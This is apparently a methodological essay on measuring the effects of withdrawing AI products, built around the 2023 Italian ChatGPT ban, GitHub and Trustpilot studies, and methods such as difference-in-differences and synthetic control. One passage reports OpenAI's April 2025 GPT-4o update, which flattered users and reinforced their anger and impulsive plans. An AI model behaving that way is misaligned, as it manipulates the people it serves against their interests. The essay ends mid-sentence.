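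log E[Y(i,t)] = a(i) + b(t) + β₁ × Italy(i) × Ban(t) + β₂ × Italy(i) × AfterLift(t) + δ × WorkingDays(i,t)

E[Y(i,t)] is the expected number of actions by user i in week t. The constants a(i) and b(t) work as before. Italy(i) equals 1 for users in Italy. Ban(t) equals 1 in the four weeks of the ban, and AfterLift(t) equals 1 in the four weeks after it. WorkingDays(i,t) is the number of working days that week in the user's country. The ratios that Bonabi and colleagues report are e^β₁ and e^β₂.

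Both coefficients use the weeks before the ban as their baseline, so β₂ compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, not with the ban itself. If Italian developers produced less during the ban and then returned to normal, β₁ would be negative and β₂ would be close to zero (a ratio close to 1).

| Outcome | Ratio during the ban (standard error) | Ratio after the ban (standard error) |
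|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.936 (0.021) | 0.993 (0.026) |
| Skill acquisition | 0.916 (0.047) | 1.013 (0.054) |
| Knowledge sharing | 0.972 (0.035) | 1.096 (0.050) |
| New projects | 1.021 (0.029) | 1.099 (0.032) |

Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent, then returned to within 1 per cent of its earlier level, which strengthens the case that losing ChatGPT caused the fall. Skill acquisition followed the same pattern, but its 8.4 per cent fall is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

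Bonabi and colleagues also report much larger effects on learning for some kinds of programming language, including a 64.5 per cent fall for specialised languages among users who had been on GitHub for a moderate length of time. Across all users, the fall for specialised languages was 29.8 per cent, which was also significant only at the 10 per cent level. Users rarely take up a new language, so splitting the data by type of user and language leaves few cases to compare.

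### Can a tool help only after it comes back?

Knowledge sharing and new projects did not clearly fall during the ban, but both ended up nearly 10 per cent above their pre-ban level. In their abstract, Bonabi and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT increased productivity by 6.4 per cent, knowledge sharing by 9.6 per cent and skill acquisition by 8.4 per cent. The productivity and skill figures come from the loss of access, but the knowledge-sharing figure comes from the weeks after access returned. If knowledge sharing were also measured from the loss of access, the effect would be about 3 per cent, which is not statistically different from zero.

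Their explanation is that ChatGPT freed up time, some of which developers spent reviewing and discussing other people's code. But Italian developers already had ChatGPT in March. Freed time can therefore explain a return to the March level, but it can explain a rise above that level only if people used ChatGPT more in May than they had before.

The ban was in the news for weeks, and the publicity may have brought ChatGPT new Italian users. The 9.6 per cent would then partly reflect the effect of using ChatGPT, but it would be a poor measure of the losses the ban caused. Comparing Italian visits to ChatGPT in March and May could test this.

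Developers may also have postponed reviews until the tool came back, but this can't explain much of the rise. Knowledge sharing was at most slightly low during the ban, by 2.8 per cent over four weeks. Making up that shortfall over the next four weeks would add about 2.8 per cent, leaving nearly 7 per cent unexplained.

The remaining possibility is an unrelated event in May. The weekly ratios after the ban are 1.033, 1.058, 1.209 and 1.106, and only the third is statistically significant. That week, 13 to 19 May, includes Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal. Many French people also take the following Friday off. The regression adjusts for the official holiday but not for the extra day. But the productivity ratio for the same week was 1.006, so a long French weekend would have had to reduce reviewing without reducing coding. That is possible if people review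 code mainly at work and write it in their spare time, but the weekly results alone can't confirm it.

### Strikes, holidays and profile locations

Before matching, about four in five users in Bonabi and colleagues' comparison group were in France, where unions held a series of national strikes against a pension reform that spring. More of the strike days fell in the eight weeks before the ban than during it. If strikes reduced coding, French output would have been unusually low before the ban and would have recovered in April, making Italy's fall look larger than it was.

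The weekly estimates show little sign of this. If strikes had cut French output, the Italian ratio should have been higher in strike weeks. Instead it was lower, at 0.986 to 0.994 in the three weeks from 4 to 24 March, which each had a national strike day, compared with 1.013 to 1.030 in the previous two weeks, which had none. School holidays in France in late February may have hidden a small effect. The strikes may also have affected software developers less than most people, because they can more easily work from home when the trains stop.

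The strikes are a bigger worry for Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper, because one of its two baseline days, 28 March, was a national strike day in France. If a French developer postponed a release from that day to the following week, France's "before" figure would fall and its "after" figure would rise, and both changes would make Italy look worse by comparison. Their 2024 paper has a strike day on each side of the ban, 28 March and 6 April, so the bias should be smaller.

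Public holidays could also matter, even though Bonabi and colleagues adjust for them. They estimate that one more working day in a week raises output by 6.9 per cent, so the ban's 6.4 per cent effect was about the same as losing one working day each week. In the fourth week of the ban, output was 7.4 per cent lower than in the last week before the ban. Italy's Liberation Day fell on the Tuesday of that fourth week, so some people may have taken the Monday off to get a four-day weekend, but the regression counts that Monday as a working day. If every Italian developer had taken it off and nobody in the comparison group had, the extra day off would account for most of that week's fall and about a quarter of the 6.4 per cent. The true share is surely lower, since plenty of people worked that Monday and Portugal has a holiday on the same Tuesday.

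All three GitHub papers rely on the location users list in their profiles. An Italian who moved to Berlin without updating their profile is counted as having lost ChatGPT, even though they still had access. Such errors usually make the estimate smaller. If 10 per cent of the "Italian" users were elsewhere, a measured fall of 6.4 per cent would mean a fall of about 7.1 per cent among those in Italy. Users in Italy who got around the block with a VPN would also reduce the estimate. The papers leave out users who list no location, and nobody knows whether those users relied on ChatGPT more or less than the rest.

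### What did investors think?

Bertomeu and colleagues instead studied how the ban affected the value of companies. They classed a firm as exposed if ChatGPT could do or speed up its industry's tasks, which in practice meant information and professional services. They left out finance because European banks were already in trouble that March. They paired each Italian firm with one of similar size and profitability in the same industry, either elsewhere in the European Union or in Britain.

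The estimate involves three subtractions. The first is the share-price return itself, which is a change over time. Bertomeu and colleagues then subtract the returns of other firms from those of exposed firms, and subtract the resulting gap in the rest of Europe from the gap in Italy. In the rest of Europe, exposed firms did 4.7 percentage points better than other firms during the ban. In Italy the gap was 8.7 points lower, which implies that exposed Italian firms did about 4 points worse than other Italian firms. More than half of the 8.7-point difference therefore comes from exposed firms doing well in the rest of Europe.

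That may be the right comparison if Italian technology firms would have shared in a European boom. But the regression weights firms by market value, so a few large ones can largely determine the result. The information industry includes telephone companies, for example, and news about a takeover of one of them would count as an effect of the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues tried other definitions of exposure, such as how attentive a firm's shareholders were likely to be to ChatGPT, and the estimates ranged from −6.8 to −9.2 per cent. They also got similar results using only British firms for comparison, which helps to rule out bias from investors expecting bans elsewhere in the EU.

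The size of the estimate is hard to explain by lost work. A firm worth 20 years of its profits would lose only about 0.4 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. A fall of 8.7 per cent makes sense only if investors expected the harm to last much longer, for example because they feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. The share prices of exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that doubts about regulation persisted. If so, the estimate mostly measures what fear of future rules cost shareholders, rather than the value of having ChatGPT for a month. Another cause that happened to affect the same firms would also explain the lack of a recovery.

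The ban had no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. This is consistent with the other result, because some firms may have gained from their competitors' loss. The 8.7 per cent is therefore not a measure of the loss to the Italian economy.

For financial analysts, Bertomeu and colleagues made a closer comparison, between those in Italy and those abroad who covered the same Italian company, so that news about the company affected both groups. Analysts in Italy issued about 0.29 fewer forecasts per company each month during the ban. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on these analysts. It uses software that detects AI-written text to show that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The fall in forecasts was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI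 writing. This links the outcome to actual use of the tool, which none of the GitHub papers could observe.

### Why do the GitHub results differ?

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at too short a period, since software takes weeks to plan, write and test. Their own results do not support this explanation. When they used only the first week of the ban, productivity fell 8.7 per cent, a larger fall than over the full four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in nearly the same week.

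The choice of outcome may explain part of the gap. Suppose a developer normally makes 40 commits a week, spread over five days, and makes only 30 after losing ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues would record a 25 per cent fall, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure would not change if the developer still produced something on all five days. Counting actions also gives more influence to very active developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, using the logarithm of the count plus one, and still found a rise for newer users. But the logarithm compresses large counts, so this result is not a fair test of whether the choice of outcome matters.

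The studies conflict most directly on inexperienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that productivity fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, with no significant change among the rest. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise among the newer half of accounts. That half should contain nearly all of the newest quarter, plus users for whom Bonabi and colleagues estimate a smaller, uncertain fall, so the different cut-offs can't explain the conflict. The studies also differ in their comparison countries and matching. Measuring both studies' outcomes for the same users would show which of these choices matters.

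Until someone does that, the estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is the more useful one for effects on work, because it has a longer baseline and output recovered when access returned. A fall in output of a few per cent is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the small standard errors suggest, partly because only one country lost access.

These figures may not hold for a similar ban now, because they describe the effects of a 2023 chatbot on people who had been able to use it for at most four months. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer developers did better without ChatGPT because they had trouble spotting its mistakes. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. If that explanation is right, newer developers could produce less if they lost access to a more accurate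 model.

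## Checking whether the groups would have moved together

The estimate of −16 assumes that abuse reports in North would have risen by 4 without the ban, which no data can confirm. But analysts can choose a comparison group that makes the assumption more believable, check how the groups moved before the withdrawal, and calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Choosing a comparison group

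When a government orders a withdrawal, the obvious comparison is another region, as France and Portugal were for Italy. People there use the same product in the same weeks, but they have different holidays, news and laws. If several regions are available, an analyst can look for one that closely resembles the treated region just before the withdrawal. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (Callaway, Dyal and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two groups' outcomes have the same distribution in the last period before the event, comparing their later levels gives the effect on the treated group under any of several sets of assumptions, including parallel trends.

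A region that also had 50 reports a week would therefore be a better match for North than South, which had 40. Subtraction and ratios would then give the same prediction: if that region rose from 50 to 55, both would predict 55 for North. But such a region may not exist, and even two regions at 50 may be poor matches if one is always near 50 and the other reached 50 only because of one bad week.

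Another option is to compare with a different product in the same region, such as a rival image editor in North. Local news and holidays would affect reports about both products. But people who lose one editor may switch to the other, which contaminates the comparison group. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, favour forecasting from past data when no clean comparison group exists, at least for short-term effects.

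The third option is to compare users of the same platform. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) does this with Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. Trustpilot links "verified" reviews to a confirmed purchase or experience, so people who fake reviews with AI are more likely to post unverified ones. The study covers ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices for developers, released a new model, or both. These events made AI cheaper or better instead of taking it away, but the comparison works the same way.

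Lerman and colleagues compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after it, using 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies. Unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for these changes, and price cuts alone had no clear effect. Firms may be using better models to attack their rivals, but the data do not show who wrote the reviews. Trustpilot removes about 6 per cent of reviews as fake, so a change in its filtering could also have affected the results.

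Unverified reviews were already about one star lower on average than verified ones. Difference-in-differences subtracts out that gap, but the gap suggests that different kinds of people write the two types of review. Angry customers often post without being asked, while businesses tend to invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Anything that suddenly annoys many customers could therefore lower unverified ratings more than verified ones.

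That may have happened on one of the ten dates. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024. The next day, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and shops. This was the first day of the study's "after" week, which ran from 19 to 25 July. Lerman and colleagues found significant changes following that release, but the outage cannot explain the significant changes they also found following releases in May and September. Repeating the pooled analysis without the July date would show how much that date affects the result.

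### What the weeks before can show

Suppose an analyst averages North's and South's weekly reports over four-week blocks. In the four blocks before the withdrawal, North averaged 8, 13, 9 and 10 more reports per week than South. Subtracting the last block's gap of 10 gives event-study points of −2, +3, −1 and 0 before the withdrawal, and the point after it is −16. The gap varied before the withdrawal but was not steadily shrinking.

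Researchers usually say a plot like this passes the "pre-trends test" if none of the earlier points differs significantly from zero. How much this shows depends on which periods the parallel trends assumption covers. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) explains that if the assumption covers every period, an earlier change in the gap contradicts it directly. If it covers only the change from the last period before the event onwards, the earlier points are indirect evidence. A study of a single withdrawal needs only the narrower assumption, so even perfectly flat earlier points cannot prove it.

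The test also misses many trends that matter. Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), took 12 papers from three leading economics journals and calculated how quickly the groups in each would have to drift apart for the test to detect the drift 80 per cent of the time. A drift that fast would often bias the result by about as much as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes by more. The test would still miss it one time in five, and slower drifts more often.

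Suppose, for example, that there is one point before the event and one after it, both equally precise, and that the groups are drifting apart at a steady rate. If the withdrawal has no effect, the two points are equally far from zero, so they are equally likely to be statistically significant. If a test of the earlier point detects the drift half the time, a test of the later point will therefore falsely find an effect half the time, which is ten times the 5 per cent error rate that researchers think they are accepting.

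The bias can be worse among studies that pass the test. Suppose removing the tool had no effect and the gap between North and South was shrinking by 3 reports per block. The point before the base block would be +3 and the point after it −3. If chance raised the gap in the base block by 3, the earlier point would be 0 and the study would pass, but the later point would be −6. Such studies will be overrepresented among those that pass. In Roth's simulations, this extra bias was as large as 103 per cent of the original bias for the first period after the event. It made the bias worse in nine of the 12 papers.

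The Trustpilot study passed its tests for all three rating outcomes, with p-values between 0.52 and 0.76. But a drift of about 0.002 stars a day in the gap between the two types of review would alone have produced the 0.017-star effect, and the test would have detected it only about one time in nine, assuming errors on different days are independent. A steady drift is not a serious explanation, because it would have changed the gap by about 1.5 stars over the two years. A disturbance like the July outage is more plausible, and no test of earlier days could have detected it.

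A longer history gives differences in trend more time to appear, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog. Many AI products are too new to have a long history, as ChatGPT was when Italy blocked it. Researchers can also decide in advance how large a departure from parallel trends they will accept in the period before the withdrawal. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) develops such a test, with confidence intervals that remain valid after a study passes the test and that depend on the size of the earlier departures.

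### How wrong can the assumption be?

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible effects. Their best-known rule limits how much the gap could have changed without the withdrawal:

size of the change in the gap without the withdrawal ≤ M × largest earlier change

The analyst chooses M. Setting it to 0 assumes parallel trends, and setting it to 1 allows a departure as large as the largest earlier one. In the example, the gap changed by +5, −4 and +1 between blocks, so the largest earlier change was 5.

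| M | North's reports without the withdrawal | Effect of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | −16 |
| 1 | 49 to 59 | −21 to −11 |
| 2 | 44 to 64 | −26 to −6 |
| 3 | 39 to 69 | −31 to −1 |
| 3.2 | 38 to 70 | −32 to 0 |

The finding that the withdrawal reduced reports holds until M reaches a breakdown value of 16 / 5 = 3.2. This calculation ignores sampling error. If the −16 had a standard error of 4, the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval would be about −8, and the breakdown value would fall to roughly 1.6. The full method also allows for error in estimating the earlier changes. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies this method to daily comments and commenters on Reddit. In that paper, the breakdown value is the largest M at which the 95 per cent interval still excludes zero.

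Whether a breakdown value of 3.2 is reassuring depends on what might have gone wrong. If reports in North would have fallen to 45 anyway after a temporary spike, the departure from parallel trends is 9, or 1.8 times the largest earlier one, and the withdrawal still reduced reports. The breakdown value also depends on the claim being tested. If the regulator needs a reduction of at least 10 to justify the ban, the breakdown value is only 6 / 5 = 1.2.

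The rule limits the change in each block, but those changes can add up, so the range widens over time. By the second block after the withdrawal, the total departure could be 10 × M. If the estimate were still −16, its breakdown value would be 1.6 before accounting for sampling error. Conclusions about long-term effects therefore require stronger assumptions than conclusions about immediate ones.

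Rambachan and Roth also offer a rule for groups that were already on different paths. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, with at most a limited change in slope. If the gap had been 16, 14, 12 and 10 in successive blocks, continuing the trend would give a gap of 8 in the next block. The actual gap was −6, so the estimated effect would be −6 − 8 = −14. Allowing the slope to change by up to 3 reports per block would give a range of −17 to −11.

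These ranges are only as reliable as the earlier data. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that analysts can weight earlier periods differently, which could help if one of them contained an unusual holiday. Combining groups that lost the product at different dates creates another problem. In an example in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), a combined effect looked robust under the first rule but nearly disappeared when the analysis left out groups with steep earlier trends. The second rule gave a range too wide to be useful. Liu (2025), in *Cohort-Anchored Robust Inference for Event-Study with Staggered Adoption*, recommends checking each group separately before combining them, which makes sense for a staged withdrawal.

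### Building a comparison from several regions

If no single region matches North well, a weighted mix of regions may match it better. A synthetic control is a mix whose weights are chosen to match the treated unit's past. Suppose two more regions, East and West, keep the tool. The table shows weekly reports per million residents, averaged over four-week blocks.

| | Four blocks before | Block after |
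|---|---|---|
| North | 46, 51, 49, 50 | 38 |
| South | 38, 38, 40, 40 | 44 |
| East | 30, 35, 33, 34 | 36 |
| West | 62, 67, 65, 66 | 66 |

The analyst first looks for weights that are zero or more, add up to one, and minimise the squared differences between the mix and North before the withdrawal:

minimise Σ over earlier blocks of [North(t) − Σ w(i) × Y(i,t)]²

Y(i,t) is the outcome in comparison region i in block t, and w(i) is that region's weight. An equal mix of East and West matches North exactly, so South gets no weight. The same mix after the withdrawal gives (36 + 66) / 2 = 51. The estimated effect is 38 − 51 = −13, smaller in size than the −16 from South alone. Analysts often judge such a result with a permutation test, which repeats the calculation as if other regions had lost the tool.

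An exact match is weaker evidence if the history is short, because the weights may be fitting chance variation. If North had more reports than any other region, no weighted average of the others could match its level. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that negative weights, or weights that do not add up to one, can then improve the fit. *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) allows both, as well as a permanent difference in level. Negative weights can produce predictions outside the range of the comparison regions, so analysts should check whether those predictions are believable.

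Synthetic difference-in-differences combines this weighting with the usual subtraction. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, set out four steps:

1. Calculate how much outcomes in the comparison regions usually change from one period to the next. This sets the size of a penalty that discourages putting nearly all the weight on a few regions.
2. Choose weights for the regions so that their mix moves in parallel with the treated region before the withdrawal. The levels may differ. East alone would already be parallel to North, always 16 reports below it.
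3. Choose weights for the earlier periods so that, in the comparison regions, their weighted average predicts the later outcomes, up to a constant.
4. Run the ordinary difference-in-differences regression with both sets of weights.

The last step minimises the weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ [Y(i,t) − a(i) − b(t) − β × Lost(i,t)]² × w(i) × v(t)

The weights from steps 2 and 3 are w(i) and v(t), and the other terms are the same as in the ordinary regression. Ordinary difference-in-differences weights all comparison regions equally and all earlier periods equally.

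The choice of method can change the estimate considerably. Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared all three methods on California's 1989 increase in cigarette taxes, using 38 other states and data from 1970 to 2000. The estimated effect was −27.4 packs per person per year with ordinary difference-in-differences, −19.8 with synthetic control and −13.4 with the combined method. The standard errors were 16.4, 7.7 and 7.6, so only the synthetic control estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level. Before the increase, California's sales had not moved in parallel with the average of the other states, which is a good reason to distrust the difference-in-differences estimate.

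*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) applies the combined method to GitHub activity. The method is sensible when there are many comparison countries and a long history. If the methods give different estimates, researchers should report all of them and find out which regions and weeks cause the difference.

### Groups at different stages of adoption

AI use often grows quickly, and some places start earlier than others. Suppose the share of adults using the image tool rises from 40 to 50 per cent in North and from 10 to 20 per cent in South. The trends are parallel in levels but not in logarithms, since use grows by 25 per cent in North and doubles in South. Trends can be parallel on both scales only if the regions start at the same level or neither changes.

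Trends in the two regions may not be parallel in either percentage points or proportional terms. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Suppose both regions follow the same logistic curve, but South is two years behind. In a year when use in North would rise from 50 to 73 per cent without the withdrawal, use in South might rise from 12 to 27 per cent. North would gain 23 points and grow by about half, while South would gain 15 points and more than double. Predicting North's growth from South's rise in points would therefore give a figure 8 points too low, and predicting it from South's growth rate would give one far too high. If abuse reports rise with use, estimates of the effect on abuse would be wrong too.

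Roth and Sant'Anna offer a partial test of whether parallel trends holds on every scale. If it does, the analyst can predict the treated group's whole distribution of outcomes without the treatment by adding the comparison group's change to each part of it. If the prediction puts a negative number of people in any part, the choice of scale matters. When they applied the test to US minimum-wage increases using data from 2007 to 2015, it predicted negative numbers of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour and rejected the assumption. With data from 2010 to 2015, it did not reject it. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, so comparing regions at a similar stage of adoption is safer.

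### A new model on the same day

OpenAI both cut prices and released a model on two of the ten dates in the Trustpilot study. Lerman and colleagues analysed these separately from the four dates with only price cuts and the four with only releases. Because there were only two combined dates, finding no effect on them is only weak evidence that there was none.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everyone on ChatGPT. After complaints, it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. From then on, both free and paying users had GPT-5, but only paying users had GPT-4o. Comparing the two groups could help separate the effect of losing GPT-4o from the effect of getting GPT-5. Analysts should group people by whether they were paying before August, since those who missed GPT-4o most could subscribe to get it back. Even so, paying users may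 have responded differently to GPT-5, for instance because they used ChatGPT more.

### When a rise in harm causes the withdrawal

Developers sometimes withdraw a model because the outcome of interest has just got worse. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

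Suppose a researcher used complaints to measure how much good the rollback did. Complaints were part of the reason for the rollback, so they were probably unusually common just before it. They might have become less common even if OpenAI had done nothing, for example because people lost interest in sharing the strangest replies.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. A developer releases many harmless updates. Weekly complaints per million users are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and each week is independent of the last. The developer rolls back any update that receives more than 30 complaints per million users in its first week. About 2 in 100 updates exceed that limit by chance, and they average 32. The next week, complaints average 20 whether or not the developer acts. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute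 the drop of 12 to the rollbacks.

A comparison group doesn't solve this. If complaints about another chatbot stayed flat, the difference-in-differences estimate would still be −12. Older data doesn't help either, because the spike happened just before the rollback. Roth makes the same point about studies of COVID-19 cases, where researchers would learn little from checking trends from years before the pandemic. Synthetic difference-in-differences can fail too. It sets the weights for earlier periods using only the comparison group, so nothing in the method reduces the weight on a week that was unusual only for the treated group.

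For the April update, the rise in complaints after the launch is probably better evidence than the fall after the rollback, because complaints made after the launch could not have caused it. Publicity could still exaggerate the rise, and a study would need users of other chatbots for comparison. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results would be more useful for measuring the update's effects if OpenAI assigned those users at random. But good feedback in the test helped persuade OpenAI to launch, so the test may have overstated how much people liked the update. Whichever data researchers use, they should treat late Sunday as the start of the withdrawal, because the new instructions changed the model's behaviour before the rollback began.

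OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 for a similar reason. *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's explanation that automated monitoring had detected more flagged content less than a week after release. A later fall in flags would be weak evidence that the rollback made users safer. A researcher with the developer's records could compare updates that just triggered a rollback with updates that narrowly avoided one. In the invented case, updates with 31 complaints and updates with 29 would both return to about 20 the next week, so the researcher could conclude that the rollbacks had made no difference.

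## How users respond to losing a model

Users can respond to a withdrawal before it happens, by rushing to use the product or leaving early. Once access ends, they may look for a workaround or switch to another tool, and over the following weeks they change how they work. Estimates for the first week and the third month can therefore differ and both be correct.

### Before access ends

A last-minute rush to use a model makes its withdrawal look more effective than it was, while early departures make it look less effective. Suppose North's regulator announces the ban four weeks ahead and some users give up the image tool at once. Weekly reports fall from 50 to 44 during those four weeks, while South stays at 40. An analyst who treats the notice period as "before" would estimate the effect as (38 − 44) − (44 − 40) = −10 instead of −16.

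If some users rush and others leave, the two responses can cancel out, so a steady number of reports during the notice period doesn't rule out anticipation. Usage logs are a better check because they show how many people left and how much the others used the tool.

Ending the "before" period at the announcement corrects the baseline but not the figures after the ban, because images that people made in a last-minute rush can circulate for weeks. If these rush images account for 5 of North's 38 weekly reports, the ban has reduced reports of newer images by 21, and the estimate should move from −16 towards −21 as the rush images stop spreading.

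Advance notice can also reduce the effect of the loss itself, because users have time to finish urgent work and set up a replacement. An estimate from a withdrawal announced months ahead may therefore understate the effect of a sudden one.

Italian users had no notice before OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on a Friday. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no difference that day between releases by Italian developers and those by Austrian and French developers. They use that Friday as the base for their day-by-day estimates, which is a problem because Italians lost access during it. Their estimate of a 50 per cent fall in releases uses the previous Monday and Tuesday as the base instead.

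### Getting around the block

Italians were looking for ways around the ban by its first working day. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky collected figures from 25 EU countries for each working day from 13 March to 7 April. These covered Google searches about VPNs and the use of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from. To predict what Italy's figures would have been without the ban, they used a generalised synthetic control, which estimates the patterns that countries share and how strongly each country follows them.

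On Monday 3 April, the index of VPN searches in Italy was 52.2 points above the prediction. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. Google sets the highest level in the chosen country and period to 100, so index points are not percentages of all Italian searches. Because the index can't exceed 100, the predicted level for that Monday was at most 47.8, and searches were at least double what the model predicted.

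The number of people connecting to Tor through ordinary relays hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 0.6 per cent (p = 0.86). But the number using "bridges", which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by about 10 per cent (p = 0.04). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that Italians chose bridges because ChatGPT would be less likely to refuse the connection. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own internet provider, but traffic reaches a website from the last relay in the chain, and the addresses of those relays are public. The extra bridge users may have had another reason for connecting.

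The search data are stronger evidence that people tried to get around the ban, but they don't show how many succeeded, because searches would have faded whether people found a working VPN or gave up. The data also cover all internet users in Italy, not just programmers.

Circumvention makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually losing access:

measured effect = (1 − share who kept access) × effect on those who lost it

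If a quarter of Italian ChatGPT users kept access during the ban, a measured fall in output of 6.4 per cent would mean that a complete block would have reduced output by 6.4 / 0.75 = 8.5 per cent. This assumes that the people who got around the ban were typical users. They were probably keener than average, in which case a complete block would have reduced output by even more.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by looking only at the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. The larger fall in that week, 8.7 per cent, is what we would expect if more people got around the ban over time. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs was highest at the start, so some people were already getting around the ban in the first week. Time spent finding and setting up a VPN would also have reduced output that week. The check therefore doesn't show how much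 VPNs affected the result.

VPNs can affect the comparison group too. If someone in North connects through a server in South, they may appear in the developer's logs as a new user in South. Analysts with access to the logs should assign each account to the region where its owner was before the announcement, and keep it there.

### Moving to another tool

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to use, because Google's Bard reached Europe in July 2023, Meta released Llama to the public that month, and Anthropic's Claude reached Europe in May 2024. They leave out Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and which Microsoft had been opening to users since February 2023. Some Italian developers may therefore have had a close substitute.

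Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether developers moved to GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that at the time only completed code as people typed. If many had switched, the ban should have reduced productivity less in projects written in languages Copilot fully supported. Productivity fell by 5.2 per cent in those projects and by 8.5 per cent in projects in unsupported languages. They regard these effects as similar and find no evidence of substantial switching.

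However, the difference of 3.3 percentage points is in the direction that switching would produce. Its standard error is nearly 5 points if the two estimates are independent, so the test could easily have missed a good deal of switching. For learning new languages, the difference is in the opposite direction, with a fall of 16.2 per cent in supported languages and 8.7 per cent in unsupported ones, but these estimates are even less precise.

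Paying customers now seem willing to switch between chatbots. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from January 2021 to April 2026. The full data cover 174 million consumers. Their main analysis uses only months when a person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million people, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for at least one of the four services.

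Only 20 to 45 per cent of customers, depending on the provider, were still paying the same company a year later. Switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues also estimated a demand model in which consumers differ a lot in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences between providers. This suggests that most paying customers who lose one service would replace it instead of giving up AI. If so, a withdrawal would reduce use of the withdrawn product far more than use of AI overall.

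Low retention alone doesn't show how users responded to losing a model, because a customer who stops paying may have moved to a rival, gone back to a free account or stopped using AI. Card records can't always distinguish these cases, and customers who return after a break make retention harder to interpret. The data also leave out free users and company accounts, which may respond differently.

The retention rates show how much turnover to expect without a withdrawal. If customers leave at a constant rate, annual retention of 45 per cent means about 6 per cent leave each month, and retention of 20 per cent means about 13 per cent do. An analyst studying a month-long suspension should therefore not attribute every cancellation to it. The treated group should include everyone who was subscribing before the announcement, because leaving out those who later cancelled would select the most loyal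 users.

A small survey suggests that some people who leave an AI product would not switch to another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. About 20 per cent said they would switch to a competitor, and about 14 per cent said they would stop using AI tools entirely. So 10 of the 24 people who said they would leave ChatGPT would not replace it. The share would probably be lower after a withdrawal, because people who would rather quit than pay a few dollars more don't value AI very highly, and a withdrawal also forces out the most committed users.

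Many users don't need to switch because they already have another tool. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses transactions from over 70,000 businesses and finds that 52 per cent of those using OpenAI or Anthropic use both. Egan and colleagues find that paying for several services is common among consumers but has become less so as the services have become more capable. Customers with only one subscription probably lose more from a withdrawal, so an analyst who can see which customers had a second one beforehand should estimate the effect separately for each group.

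Switching can still be slow or difficult. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that users can't easily take their conversation history to another provider, and that companies have to set up coding agents again, with new permissions and connections to their software. A casual user might replace a chatbot in minutes, while a company with an agent built into its testing system might need weeks. The effect of a withdrawal should shrink over time for both, but much faster for the casual user.

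### The effect per person who stopped

Since many users switch, it is natural to ask how much the outcome changed for each person who really stopped. Suppose a survey finds that the share of North's residents using any AI image editor fell from 10 to 6 per cent after the ban, while South's share stayed the same. That is 40,000 fewer users per million residents. Dividing the effect on reports by the effect on use gives:

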